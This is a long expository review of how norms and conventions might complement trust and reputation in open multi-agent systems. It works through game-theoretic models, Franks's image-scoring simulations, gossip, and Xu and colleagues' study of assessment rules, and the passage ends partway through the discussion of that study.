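# Norms and Conventions as a Complement to Trust and Reputation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems

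## What reputation does, what conventions do, and why each might need the other

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, robots or other decision-makers that act on their own and affect one another's results. It is open when independently built agents can join and leave, with no central authority over them. Examples include file-sharing networks, many online markets, and ad-hoc wireless networks, in which devices relay one another's messages. A designer of an agent for such a system cannot assume that the other agents have compatible aims, and nobody in the system can order them to behave well.

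Researchers have two well-established kinds of remedy. With trust and reputation, an agent estimates how reliable another agent is before dealing with it. With norms and conventions, a population settles on shared ways of acting. The two remedies address different problems, as two small games show.

### Coordination and cooperation as games

The payoffs below come from *Supporting cooperation and coordination in open multi-agent systems* (Franks, 2013), which uses them to introduce the two problems. In the coordination game, two agents each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff, then the column agent's.

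| Coordination game | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays 0** | 4, 4 | −1, −1 |
| **Plays 1** | −1, −1 | 4, 4 |

The better action depends on what an agent expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will play 0 with probability *p*, then playing 0 is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 on average and playing 1 is worth 4 − 5*p*, so 0 is better when *p* is above one half. Two agents that toss coins match half the time and average 1.5 each, while two agents that both expect the same action get 4 every time. Both playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone, and so is both playing 1.

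The prisoner's dilemma has the same shape on paper and a quite different logic.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other agent does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. A shared expectation of cooperation slightly increases the incentive to defect, because an agent gains 2 points by defecting if it is certain its partner will cooperate, and only 1 if it expects its partner to defect.

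Most models of reputation use the simpler donation game, which *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. One agent, the donor, may give up *c* to provide another agent, the recipient, with a larger benefit *b*. If two agents each take a turn as donor, each ends up with *b* − *c* when both help and with nothing when neither does. If only one helps, that agent ends up with −*c* and the other with *b*. Refusing always leaves the donor better off by exactly *c*, which makes the algebra easy.

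### What a convention settles, and where it takes a norm

A convention is one of several workable ways of acting that agents follow because they expect others to follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* treated a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this is arguably still the received view in philosophy. The paper gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works if the group settles on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some regularities are not conventions, such as the fact that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes.

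In the coordination game, "everyone plays 0" meets all of Lewis's conditions for a convention, in the version that Franks sets out. Nearly everyone conforms to the regularity and expects nearly everyone else to conform. The agents have roughly the same preferences over the outcomes and, given that most conform, would rather have one more agent conform than not. A rival regularity, "everyone plays 1", would have met the same conditions if most agents had followed it instead. Lewis allowed for degrees, so a regularity can be more or less conventional. Researchers who run simulations usually want a cut-off, and many use one from James Kittock's 1993 work, under which a convention exists once 90 to 100 per cent of agents follow it 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

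An agent that reasons only about what the other expects it to expect never reaches a decision, so its expectations need another source. Lewis named two. An option may be salient, meaning that it stands out for some reason, good or bad, or it may have precedent, meaning that agents have seen others choose it before. Precedent grows stronger with use, because each choice that follows an expectation gives other agents more reason to hold that expectation.

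*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that a self-driving car and everyone around it benefit if the car knows local driving conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Computer scientists often use a simpler definition. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) define a "social law" as a restriction on the actions open to agents, and a convention as a social law that leaves each agent just one action. Because this definition doesn't involve expectations, it also covers "always cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma. They show that agents could rationally accept this restriction, since it raises an agent's guaranteed minimum payoff from 1 to 3 with the payoffs above. But they assume that a central authority guarantees compliance once all agents have agreed. An open system has no such authority, so every agent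 that has accepted the restriction can still gain 2 points by breaking it.

The prisoner's dilemma calls for a norm, a shared rule of behaviour that carries an obligation, so that breaking it may bring punishment. If others catch a defector with probability *d* and fine it *F*, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − *dF* on average, and cooperation becomes the better choice once *dF* exceeds 2. If they catch only half of all defections, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. A file-sharing network whose members refuse to serve anyone that downloads without uploading would have a norm in this sense.

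Some agents must do the punishing, though, and they usually lose something by it. In political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 simulation, agents varied in boldness, their readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness, their readiness to punish others at a loss to themselves. Axelrod found that a norm could become stable this way. Franks reports later work that casts doubt on the result, because the norm may not last over long periods and may fail when a network limits which agents meet. A punishment that burdens the punisher less would help, and reputation can make one possible. Agents that refuse to help a known defector deprive it of the benefit *b* and avoid losing *c* themselves.

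### Trust, reputation and the rules behind them

Trust is an agent's estimate, based on direct experience, of how likely another agent is to do its part. For example, a device in an ad-hoc wireless network can record which neighbours passed its messages on and route later messages through the dependable ones. Such records support direct reciprocity, in which an agent that helps a partner can expect help back from that partner. Direct reciprocity works only if the two meet repeatedly, and in a large system with a changing population they may never meet again.

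Reputation is an estimate of an agent's reliability based on what others have seen or reported. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a well-known example. The algorithm gives each member of a file-sharing network a single score based on its upload history, so that others can avoid fake files. The paper calls this score a "global trust value", but in the terms used here it is a reputation, since a member can consult it about a stranger. Reputation supports indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps others receives help from third parties.

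Indirect reciprocity depends on two separate decisions, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes as how to act given a partner's reputation and how to assess what a donor has done. An action rule governs the first decision, and an assessment rule governs the second. Many papers call an assessment rule a "social norm". This can be confusing because an assessment rule on its own does not oblige anyone to do anything, unlike a norm in the sense used on the previous pages.

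An action rule can be as simple as the pair of numbers used in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, the probability of helping a bad partner and the probability of helping a good one. If each probability must be 0 or 1, there are four rules: help everyone (1, 1), help no one (0, 0), help only the good (0, 1) and help only the bad (1, 0). The paper leaves out the last because it never becomes common. Agents that help only the good are called discriminators. Real agents can follow less simple patterns. In *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, cooperation generally rose with the partner's public score, but when reasoning models were cued that their choice was private, they sometimes defected more against a partner with a score of +5 than against one with +4.

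Assessment rules differ in how much the observer takes into account. The simplest is image scoring, which in its original form raises an agent's score by one for each cooperative act and lowers it by one for each refusal, whoever the partner was. Under other rules, the observer also considers the partner's reputation. If reputations are only good or bad, an observer has four situations to judge, which allows sixteen rules. Four of these dominate the literature. The table gives the reputation a donor receives under each, with image scoring in its good-or-bad version.

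| Assessment rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The four rules differ only in how they judge actions toward bad partners, and this affects how far the damage from an error spreads. Suppose agent A, because of a fault, fails to help someone and gets a bad name. B, a discriminator, then refuses to help A. Under image scoring, B gets a bad name too, so C refuses B and loses its own good name in turn. Under simple standing or stern judging, B keeps its good name and the chain stops at A. Under shunning, B gets a bad name whatever it does, because any dealing with a bad partner brings one. Under stern judging, by contrast,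 every encounter offers one move that earns a good name and one that earns a bad name, so any agent can restore its name with a single act. *Stern-Judging*, the paper that named the rule, credits the rule's success partly to this property.

Jiang and colleagues' formulas quantify the weakness of image scoring. Their full model includes a natural resource that grows or shrinks with the agents' behaviour, but when the resource is held at its most abundant, the model reduces to the ordinary donation game with one shared set of reputations. A donor that refuses to help a bad partner saves *c*. Under image scoring, refusing also deprives it of a good name with probability about 0.94, if 2 per cent of intended acts of help fail and observers misjudge 2 per cent of what they see. A good name brings in *b* from each discriminator that the agent meets later, so if discriminators make up a share *f*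 of the population, refusal benefits the donor only while *c* is greater than 0.94*bf*.

When *b* is five times *c*, discriminators earn more than agents that help everyone only while discriminators make up less than about 21 per cent of the population. Above that share, agents that help everyone multiply at their expense until the share falls back to 21 per cent. Defectors break even at the same share, so the population drifts to the point where discriminators no longer keep defectors at a disadvantage. Simple standing and shunning avoid this because a donor's reputation is the same whether or not it helps a bad partner, so refusing saves *c* without harming its reputation. Under stern judging, refusing also earns the donor a good reputation.

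*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) reports that in standard models of shared reputation, where everyone accepts one observer's judgment, stern judging yields the most cooperation and simple standing yields nearly as much. Image scoring and shunning generally do not raise cooperation above 50 per cent in these models.

All this assumes public reputations. A reputation is public when every agent uses the same one, either because a registry publishes it or because it has spread by gossip, meaning that agents pass it on to others who did not see the behaviour. It is private when each agent forms its own from what it observed. Private observers can disagree even if they all use the same assessment rule, since one may misread an action or they may have watched different encounters. An agent that refuses to help a partner it considers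 bad then looks like a defector to anyone who considers that partner good, so observers come to disagree about both agents. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that stern judging, the best rule with public reputations, supported no stable cooperation with private ones unless observers took the donor's point of view into account.

### Choosing a partner and choosing an action

Franks argues that the two kinds of mechanism are highly complementary because trust and reputation influence an agent's choice of partner, while norms and conventions influence its choice of action. A system could therefore run both in parallel, and the case for doing so depends on what each mechanism lacks.

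Reputation requires lasting identities. If agents are anonymous, or can return under a new name, nobody can connect them with their records. A good record also doesn't determine what to do in a coordination game. Two delivery robots with spotless reputations still collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even if each is certain that the other means well. Conventions address both problems. Agents can keep left without knowing who the others are, so a newcomer that knows the convention can deal with a stranger immediately.

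A convention, however, gives no protection against cheats. Agents follow it because doing so is in their interest, and it has no force where that interest is absent. A member of a file-sharing network can follow every convention for formatting and sending requests and still deliver a corrupt file. Other members need its record from past exchanges to judge whether its files are likely to be sound.

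The division between reputation and conventions is less clear in practice than in the argument. Most donation-game models pair agents at random, so reputation affects only whether the donor helps, which is a choice of action rather than of partner. A looser division still holds, in which agents use reputation to decide who deserves cooperation and conventions to decide what form a successful interaction takes.

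Reputation also already depends on something like a convention. If an agent helps a bad partner, an observer who uses simple standing rates the agent as good, while one who uses stern judging rates it as bad. When these observers exchange reports, they mean different things by "good", a mismatch like that of two players who pick 0 and 1. The comparison is imperfect because assessment rules, unlike Lewis's conventions, are not arbitrary. A population that settles on image scoring does worse than one that settles on stern judging. Still, *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* treats agreement about reputations, along with their accuracy, as necessary for reputation to work at all.

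### Two open questions

If reputation and conventions do complement each other, either could help the other. Simulations of image scoring suggested one of these possibilities, and Franks later proposed both as future work but tested neither.

Norms and conventions may make reputation work better by reducing strategy diversity, which is how widely the agents in a population differ in their action rules, assessment rules or conventions. Franks had action rules in mind. An agent rarely knows a partner's full record, so it sometimes helps or refuses when it would have done the opposite had it known more. These choices are called misclassified interactions. In a population with a few similar action rules, a partial record should be a better guide to the rest of the record, and an agent with no record to consult can fall back on what most agents do.

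There are reasons to doubt that reducing diversity will support cooperation. A population of defectors is uniform and perfectly predictable. A population that helps everyone is just as uniform, but a single defector can exploit it. So it is not enough for misclassified interactions to fall; cooperation must also rise. A shared assessment rule may not be enough either, because the results on private reputations show that cooperation can fail even when all observers use the same rule. Agents may also need to share information. Conventions that make everyone act alike are not always desirable. In the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, people want to visit a bar on a night when it is neither empty nor packed, and in the version that Franks describes, the best outcome has a seventh of them going on each night of the week.

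A fair test must vary strategy diversity while a reputation system is running and compare the resulting levels of cooperation. A study that shows just a convention spreading, or just reputation sustaining cooperation, addresses only half of the question.

The other possibility is that reputation helps agents choose among conventions. In reputation-weighted adoption, an agent gives more weight to the behaviour of reputable agents when deciding which norm, convention or strategy to adopt. Franks proposed this to limit the influence of agents that adopt undesirable conventions.

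The coordination game suggests when this could backfire. Suppose 30 per cent of a population, all of them reputable, play 0, and the other 70 per cent play 1. An agent that meets partners at random earns 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 on average if it copies the reputable minority, and 4 − 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 if it copies the majority. When the two conventions are equally good, such an agent does better by following the more common one, whatever the reputations of those who follow it. Reputation becomes useful if one convention is better and reputable agents are more likely to have found it. It also becomes useful if the agent can pick its partners, because an agent that plays 0 and deals only with the reputable 30 per cent earns 4 every time.

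## Henry Franks's simulations of image scoring and the hypothesis they suggested

The suggestion that norms and conventions could make reputation work better came from simulations that did not include norms or conventions. In chapter 3 of the thesis, Franks studied how image scoring performs when agents see only a fraction of one another's interactions, as they would in an ad-hoc wireless network or a file-sharing system. Other reputation models give more accurate estimates but need more memory and computation than small devices may have, so Franks chose image scoring for its simplicity.

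### How the model works

Franks rebuilt the basic model from Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998), then added networks and gossip. The population has 100 agents, each with a strategy *k*, a whole number from −5 to 6 that serves as its action rule. Each agent also keeps an image score, from −5 to 5, for every agent it has seen act.

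1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient.
2. The donor looks up its own image score for the recipient, or assumes 0 if it has none. If the score is at least *k*, the donor helps, which costs it 0.1 and gives the recipient 1. Otherwise nobody gains or loses anything.
3. About a tenth of the agents see what happened. They raise or lower their scores for the donor accordingly.
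4. After *m* such interactions, the agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, so an agent that earned twice the average leaves two copies of its strategy on average. One copy in a thousand gets a random strategy instead.

An agent with *k* = −5 helps everyone, because no score is lower than −5, and one with *k* = 6 helps nobody. Franks calls strategies from −5 to −2 unconditionally cooperative, −1 and 0 conditionally cooperative, and 1 to 6 selfish. The selfish label makes sense even for *k* = 1, because all scores start at 0. An agent with *k* = 1 will help anyone with a good record, but it begins each round by refusing everyone and leaves it to others to help first.

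The program also keeps a complete score for each agent, based on everything the agent has done. Franks counts an interaction as misclassified if the donor, using its own *k*, would have made the opposite choice had it known the recipient's complete score. An incorrect cooperation gives a selfish agent a payoff that helps it reproduce. An incorrect refusal lowers the donor's score, so other agents may then refuse to help the donor. The agents never find out which of their choices were mistakes.

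### The cycle of strategies

Nowak and Sigmund found that the population keeps cycling, even when everyone knows everyone's score. Discriminators can displace defectors because they help one another and refuse to help defectors. Once the defectors have gone, everybody has a good score, so discriminators help everybody and earn exactly what unconditional cooperators earn. Selection then favours neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up and down by chance. When that share is high enough, defectors can exploit the unconditional cooperators and take over again. Sigmund and Brandt describe unconditional altruists as making a population of discriminators more vulnerable to defectors.

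Nowak and Sigmund also worked out a simplified version with only good and bad scores. With two interactions per lifetime in each role and Franks's payoffs, once a population has lost its defectors, its resistance to new ones depends on its share of discriminators. If discriminators make up more than 2*c*/*b*, or 20 per cent, the new defectors die out at once. If discriminators make up less than *c*/(*b* − *c*), about 11 per cent, the defectors take over. Between those levels, the defectors multiply at first, but discriminators then gain at the expense of the unconditional cooperators and the defectors vanish, leaving more discriminators than before the invasion.

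Defectors therefore succeed only if they invade rarely. Frequent invasions keep the share of discriminators high, while a long period without them lets it drift down to the dangerous level. In this model, a steady trickle of unwelcome action rules protects cooperation, which counts against trying to protect it by making agents more alike.

### More interactions, more selfishness

Franks ran each setting 20 times for 10,000 generations and averaged the results over each full run, because a single generation might fall anywhere in the cycle. The main experiment raised the number of interactions per round from 1,000 to 50,000, which raised the number each agent takes part in over its lifetime from 20 to 1,000. Others still see only about a tenth of them. The table shows the results for a population in which anyone can meet anyone and for a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many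 connections and most have few.

| Interactions per round | Selfish agents, fully connected | Misclassified, fully connected | Selfish agents, scale-free | Misclassified, scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 3.71% | 91% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 3.76% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 5.71% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 30% | 6.94% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 5.93% | 1% | 2.2% |

In the fully connected population, the selfish share tripled and misclassified interactions became more common, peaking at 20,000 interactions before declining. Very short rounds also reduced cooperation because few agents had any record to judge by, so cooperation did best at intermediate round lengths. The selfish share was 54 per cent with 125 interactions per round and 32 per cent with 300.

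Some of Franks's figures are inconsistent, but the differences are small and don't change the trend. For 1,000 interactions, the text gives a selfish share below 10 per cent and a misclassification rate of 3.2 per cent, while the table gives 13 per cent and 3.71 per cent. For 50,000 interactions, the text gives 40 per cent and 5.7 per cent, while the table gives 39 per cent and 5.93 per cent. The share of refusals that were mistakes peaks at 58 per cent in the discussion and at 62 per cent in the chapter's conclusions.

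Franks's results differ much more from those of Nowak and Sigmund, who had simulated 100 agents with 1,000 interactions per round and about ten observers for each interaction. Cooperative strategies (those with *k* of 0 or less) averaged 18 per cent of their population but make up 87 per cent in Franks's table, although Franks describes the two set-ups as equivalent. The length of the runs may explain some of the difference. Nowak and Sigmund averaged over ten million generations, in which about a million mutants would appear, while Franks's runs of 10,000 generations would each produce about a thousand. If long spells of defection are typical but take a while to begin, short runs would miss many of them. Whatever the cause, the trends in Franks's results are more reliable than the levels of cooperation.

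### From mixed populations to mistakes

Most mistakes at 1,000 interactions per round were refusals of agents who deserved help. Franks reports that 26.4 per cent of refusals were incorrect, compared with 0.24 per cent of acts of help. Given the overall error rate of 3.2 per cent, this implies that donors refused in about one interaction in nine, and that about 30 of the 32 mistakes in an average round were refusals.

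Franks's explanation is that gaps in the record matter more when the population has a mix of strategies. A donor that knows almost nothing about the recipient is probably right to help if nearly everyone is cooperative, or to refuse if nearly everyone is selfish. In a mixed population neither guess is safe, so donors with partial records make more mistakes. Franks reasoned that norms and conventions narrow the range of strategies, so they should reduce these mistakes and make reputation more effective.

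The diversity in this argument is in the agents' action rules, since they differ only in *k* and all use the same assessment rule. Two small calculations, not from the thesis, show which parts of the argument are correct and what is missing from it.

As a first illustration of judging by a small sample, suppose a donor has seen a partner act three times and judges it by what it did in most of them. If the partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the donor wrongly judges it uncooperative after seeing two or three refusals, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³ = 0.028. If the partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4³ = 0.352.

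The error here depends on how consistent each partner is, and agents can be consistent without being alike. If half the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half refuses 90 per cent of the time, the donor still errs only 2.8 per cent of the time. Diversity affects the error indirectly, by changing how consistently discriminators behave. A discriminator that meets bad partners 10 per cent of the time builds up a record of 90 per cent cooperation. If it meets them 40 per cent of the time, its record falls to 60 per cent, which makes it much harder to judge even though its rule hasn't changed.

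Illustration 2 uses base rates. A donor now receives a report on each partner that is right 80 per cent of the time, and it also knows what share of the population is reliable. If half the agents are reliable, the donor can do no better than follow the report, and it errs 20 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent are reliable, even a partner with a bad report is probably reliable, because of every 100 partners, 19 are reliable agents with a mistaken bad report and only 4 are unreliable agents with a correct one. The donor then does best to help everyone, and it errs 5 per cent of the time.

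That is a large improvement in accuracy, and it fits Franks's reasoning well. But the donor has achieved it by ignoring reputation altogether. All its remaining mistakes are gifts to unreliable agents, who always receive help, give nothing in return and so reproduce faster than anyone else. The donor has reason to use the reports again only once the share of reliable agents drops below 80 per cent. Fewer mistakes therefore do not necessarily mean that the reputation system is working better.

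### Does the argument hold up?

Franks never varied diversity on its own. The evidence linking diversity to mistakes comes from the last step in the table, from 20,000 to 50,000 interactions, where the selfish share rose by nine points and misclassified interactions fell by one. Franks takes this as a sign that a less mixed population makes fewer mistakes. But moving from 30 to 39 per cent selfish makes the population more mixed. The chance that two agents picked at random are one selfish and one cooperative rises from 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42 per cent to 2 × 0.39 × 0.61 = 48 per cent, so on Franks's account mistakes should have become more common.

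Even this calculation may be misleading, because the figures are averages over a population that cycles. An average of 39 per cent selfish could mean a stable mixture, or a population that is never mixed because it is entirely selfish in 39 per cent of generations and entirely cooperative in the rest. Testing whether mixed populations make more mistakes would require comparing the mix with the error rate in each generation.

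Besides changing the agents' information, raising the number of interactions from 20 to 1,000 makes payoffs depend less on luck, so selection follows small differences in earnings more closely. Also, because image scores stop at −5 and 5, an agent's complete score mostly reflects its recent acts. An observer that sees one act in ten needs a much longer stretch of history to form its own score, so in a long round observers' scores could be out of date. Either effect could produce some of the trend in the table, regardless of how diverse the action rules are.

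The count of misclassified interactions is a poor measure of how well reputation works, because a population of defectors can produce fewer misclassifications than a population of cooperators. An agent with *k* = −5 or *k* = 6 cannot misclassify anyone, because its choice does not depend on the score. A population of such agents therefore makes no mistakes without using reputation at all. The scale-free network came close to this with 1,000 interactions per round, where 91 per cent of agents were selfish and only 1.2 per cent of interactions were misclassified. With 5,000 interactions, hardly any agents were selfish, but 1.8 per cent of interactions were misclassified.

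A norm of helping everyone would also fail, because it would leave the population open to defectors, as in the Nowak-Sigmund cycle. To make reputation work better, a norm would have to get agents to converge on discrimination, by discouraging them both from helping defectors and from refusing to help cooperators. The rule against helping defectors could be hard to enforce, because in a cooperative population an over-generous agent earns as much as anyone else and does no visible harm. A coordination convention such as keeping left would not help, because it would not change any agent's *k*.

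Some evidence suggests that restricting action rules can support cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations without unconditional cooperators and found that cooperative populations lasted much longer. They varied the available action rules while a reputation system was running, which is close to the test Franks's hypothesis needs. However, they removed one particular rule, so the result does not show that fewer rules help in general. Everyone also knew everyone's score in those runs, so there were no misclassified interactions to prevent. Cooperation lasted longer because defectors had no unconditional cooperators to exploit, which is a different mechanism from the one Franks proposed.

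Franks writes in the section on future research, "In this thesis, we have not investigated this hypothesis". In the thesis's final remarks, however, Franks cites the chapter on image scoring as a reason to think that norms and conventions can "significantly reduce the impact of incomplete information" when combined with trust and reputation. The simulations do not support a claim that strong, since no run included a norm or a convention.

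Franks also sets out the converse of the hypothesis, the reputation-weighted adoption of norms and conventions. The third chapter contains no evidence for or against this idea, because its agents inherit their strategies rather than choose them, and strategies spread only through payoff.

### Gossip as a rival remedy

Franks did test gossip as a remedy. Gossip fills in gaps in a donor's record, whereas a norm would improve the donor's guesses about what is missing. In the simulations, each observer of an interaction sends its current score for the donor to a randomly chosen neighbour. The neighbour updates its own score and passes the message on, for up to five steps.

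The selfish share fell with gossip in every synthetic network for which Franks tabulates the comparison. In the fully connected population with 125 interactions per round, it fell from 54 to 42 per cent. The largest drop, from 51 to 33 per cent, was in a scale-free network with 300 interactions. The smallest, from 57 to 53 per cent, was in a random network with 125.

Franks also tried gossip on eight samples of real networks, four from Enron emails and four from co-authorship among physicists. These populations had 1,000 agents and 1,000 interactions per round, so each agent took part in only two on average. Franks compared four ways for an agent to use the messages it received. The averages below are calculated from Franks's figures for the eight networks.

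| What the agent does with the messages | Average selfish share | Networks where selfishness rose |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 32.5% | – |
| Averages them with its own score | 34.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Takes the median of the messages | 27.8% | 4 of 8 |
| Replaces its score with their average | 19.8% | None |
| Adopts the latest message | 16.4% | None |

Averaging messages with one's own score did worst, probably because an agent with no information counts its default score of 0 as evidence. Franks included the median because people are thought to treat gossip in a similar way, by going with the majority. *The Reciprocity Gradient* summarises an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues in which people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable. But using the median made selfishness worse in half of the real networks.

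Franks gives the average reduction on the real networks as about 18 percentage points. That figure matches the average for the best rule on each network, but a designer would not know in advance which rule was best. Across all four rules, the reduction averages about 8 points. The thesis's headline figure of 25 points comes from a single Enron sample in which agents adopted the latest message.

Gossip also required about 143 messages per interaction, a lot for a mechanism intended for devices with little power or bandwidth. It did little when the cost of helping was high, recovering some of the lost cooperation when the cost was half the benefit and none when it was nine tenths. This is consistent with Nowak and Sigmund's analysis. In their simplified model, discriminators can hold out against defectors only if the probability of knowing a partner's score exceeds *c*/*b*, so an agent must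 know the scores of more than half of its partners in the first case and more than nine tenths in the second.

These results are hard to compare with the hypothesis about norms, because the donors lack information in different ways. Franks's tables on gossip cover populations with few interactions, where donors often have no record of their partners. The idea that mixed populations cause mistakes came from populations with very many interactions, where donors have long but partial records.

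Another experiment raises doubts about whether information improves cooperation by reducing misclassified interactions. When only the participants could see an interaction, gossip lowered the selfish share by about 10 percentage points with 100 agents and by less than 5 with 1,000, but the number of misclassified interactions did not fall significantly. Showing that norms affect misclassification would therefore not be enough to establish their effect on cooperation.

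More recent work also suggests that gossip is most useful where agents can observe little directly. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its rewards, to train 15 agents to play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five that changed every step. The agents learned to defect without reputation, but with it they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, however far gossip travelled. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because the constant reshuffling let agents observe much of the population directly.

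How far gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which agents see only their surroundings and collect apples, which stop growing back in any patch the agents strip bare. Agents without reputation ended with an average return of about 50, while all the groups with reputation exceeded 110 and collected more as gossip spread more widely. Gossip that reached everyone also made the returns less equal. Wu and Silva think this may be because the whole population could then punish an agent with a bad reputation.

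Wu and Silva's agents had an extra reason to cooperate, since each agent's own reputation counted towards its reward and could add as much per step as defecting did. All the agents used the same fixed assessment rule, so the study compares different amounts of gossip but does not test the effect of diverse assessment rules.

Wu and Silva, like Franks, assume that agents pass on what they believe. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) makes the same assumption, and reports that gossip combined with a choice of partners let cooperation spread even in large groups. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists dishonest gossip among the unsolved problems. The assumption is a serious limitation in an open system, where a member may profit from a rival's bad reputation. A shared norm avoids this problem because a donor that falls back on it doesn't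 rely on what others report.

### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test of the hypothesis would need few changes to the model. One could fix the number of interactions, the share of agents that observe each one and the network, and vary only the range of strategies that agents may hold. Agents could be limited to strategies −1 and 0, limited to the cooperative strategies, or allowed all twelve, with the same supply of defectors in each case. The test would compare how often agents help and also record misclassified interactions. If narrower ranges led to more help only when they excluded unconditional cooperators, the benefit would come from protecting discrimination rather than from reducing diversity.

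Franks did not return to the question in the thesis, whose later chapters deal with steering conventions with small groups of planted agents. Franks and Griffiths (2015) returned to image scoring in *Robust Reputation in Decentralized Markets*, but they proposed gossip as the remedy for incomplete information, with four simple ways of combining the messages. Neither appears to have published the missing experiment since. Researchers in evolutionary game theory and machine learning have come closer to it, mostly by varying the assessment rules that Franks held fixed.

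## Letting agents choose their own rules for judging others

In Franks's model, every agent judged others by image scoring, and only the action rules varied. *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019) lets both action and assessment rules vary. Its agents play the donation game and share one set of public reputations, but each has its own assessment rule and can switch to another. The paper then limits which assessment rules agents can adopt and measures how often they still help. It is therefore the closest existing test of whether reducing strategy diversity, in this case diversity of assessment rules, makes reputation work better.

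### Sixty-four strategies

Reputations are either good or bad. Each agent has one of the four possible action rules, including helping only the bad, and one of the 16 possible assessment rules, which makes 64 possible strategies. Xu and colleagues write an assessment rule as four digits, with 1 for a good reputation and 0 for a bad one. In order, the digits give the donor's new reputation after helping a good partner, refusing a good partner, helping a bad partner and refusing a bad partner. Stern judging is 1001, simple standing is 1011, image scoring is 1010 and shunning is 1000. The rule 1111 always assigns a good reputation.

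Some of these strategies are the same behaviour under different labels. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), whose model Xu and colleagues extend, point out in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* that "good" and "bad" have no meaning at the outset. Everyone in a population could label helpful agents "bad" and help only agents with that label.

Every assessment rule therefore has a twin with the labels swapped. Moving the last two digits to the front and then changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 gives the twin, so shunning, 1000, becomes 1101. Stern judging is its own twin, so it works whichever label a population comes to prefer. When Santos and colleagues imposed it on a simulated population, the agents spent about half the time helping only those labelled good and half helping only those labelled bad, and they cooperated in both cases. If each pair of twins counts as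 one rule, only ten of the 16 rules are distinct.

### How reputations and strategies change

After two agents interact, the model updates the reputation of one of them, chosen at random. The partner uses its own rule to assess what that agent did, and the whole community adopts the verdict. An agent's reputation thus depends on the assessment rules of the agents it meets, not on its own rule.

An intended act of help fails 8 per cent of the time. Agents misread a partner's reputation 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of updates record the wrong verdict. The following calculation leaves out the misreadings and is for a population of discriminators that all use stern judging. A discriminator that meets a good partner gets a good reputation with probability 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.912. One that meets a bad partner refuses to help and gets a good reputation with probability 0.99.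 The share of agents with good reputations, *g*, stops changing when *g* = 0.912*g* + 0.99(1 − *g*), which gives *g* = 0.918. Agents then help in 0.918 × 0.92, or about 84 per cent, of their encounters.

Strategies change much more slowly, after reputations have settled. An agent compares its average payoff with that of another agent and copies the other's action rule and assessment rule together with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is its own payoff minus the other's. This probability is 73 per cent if the other agent earns 1 more and 50 per cent if they earn the same, so a strategy can spread by luck alone.

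Very occasionally, an agent tries a random strategy instead. Xu and colleagues assume that this is so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. The population therefore almost always shares a single strategy, and it jumps between 64 such uniform states. They use the probability of each jump to calculate how much time the population spends in each state over the long run and how often its members help. Their default population size is 50, so a new strategy that earns the same as the old one takes over one time in 50. The recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Santos and colleagues used the same payoffs and error rates, so the results can be compared directly.

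### Cooperation under free choice

When everyone must use stern judging, agents help in about 84 per cent of encounters. Xu and colleagues' results imply this figure, which is close to the calculation above. When agents choose their own assessment rules, cooperation reaches only 7 per cent of the best imposed level in small populations and about 3 per cent in populations of more than 50. In a population of about 50, this means agents help in two or three of every hundred encounters.

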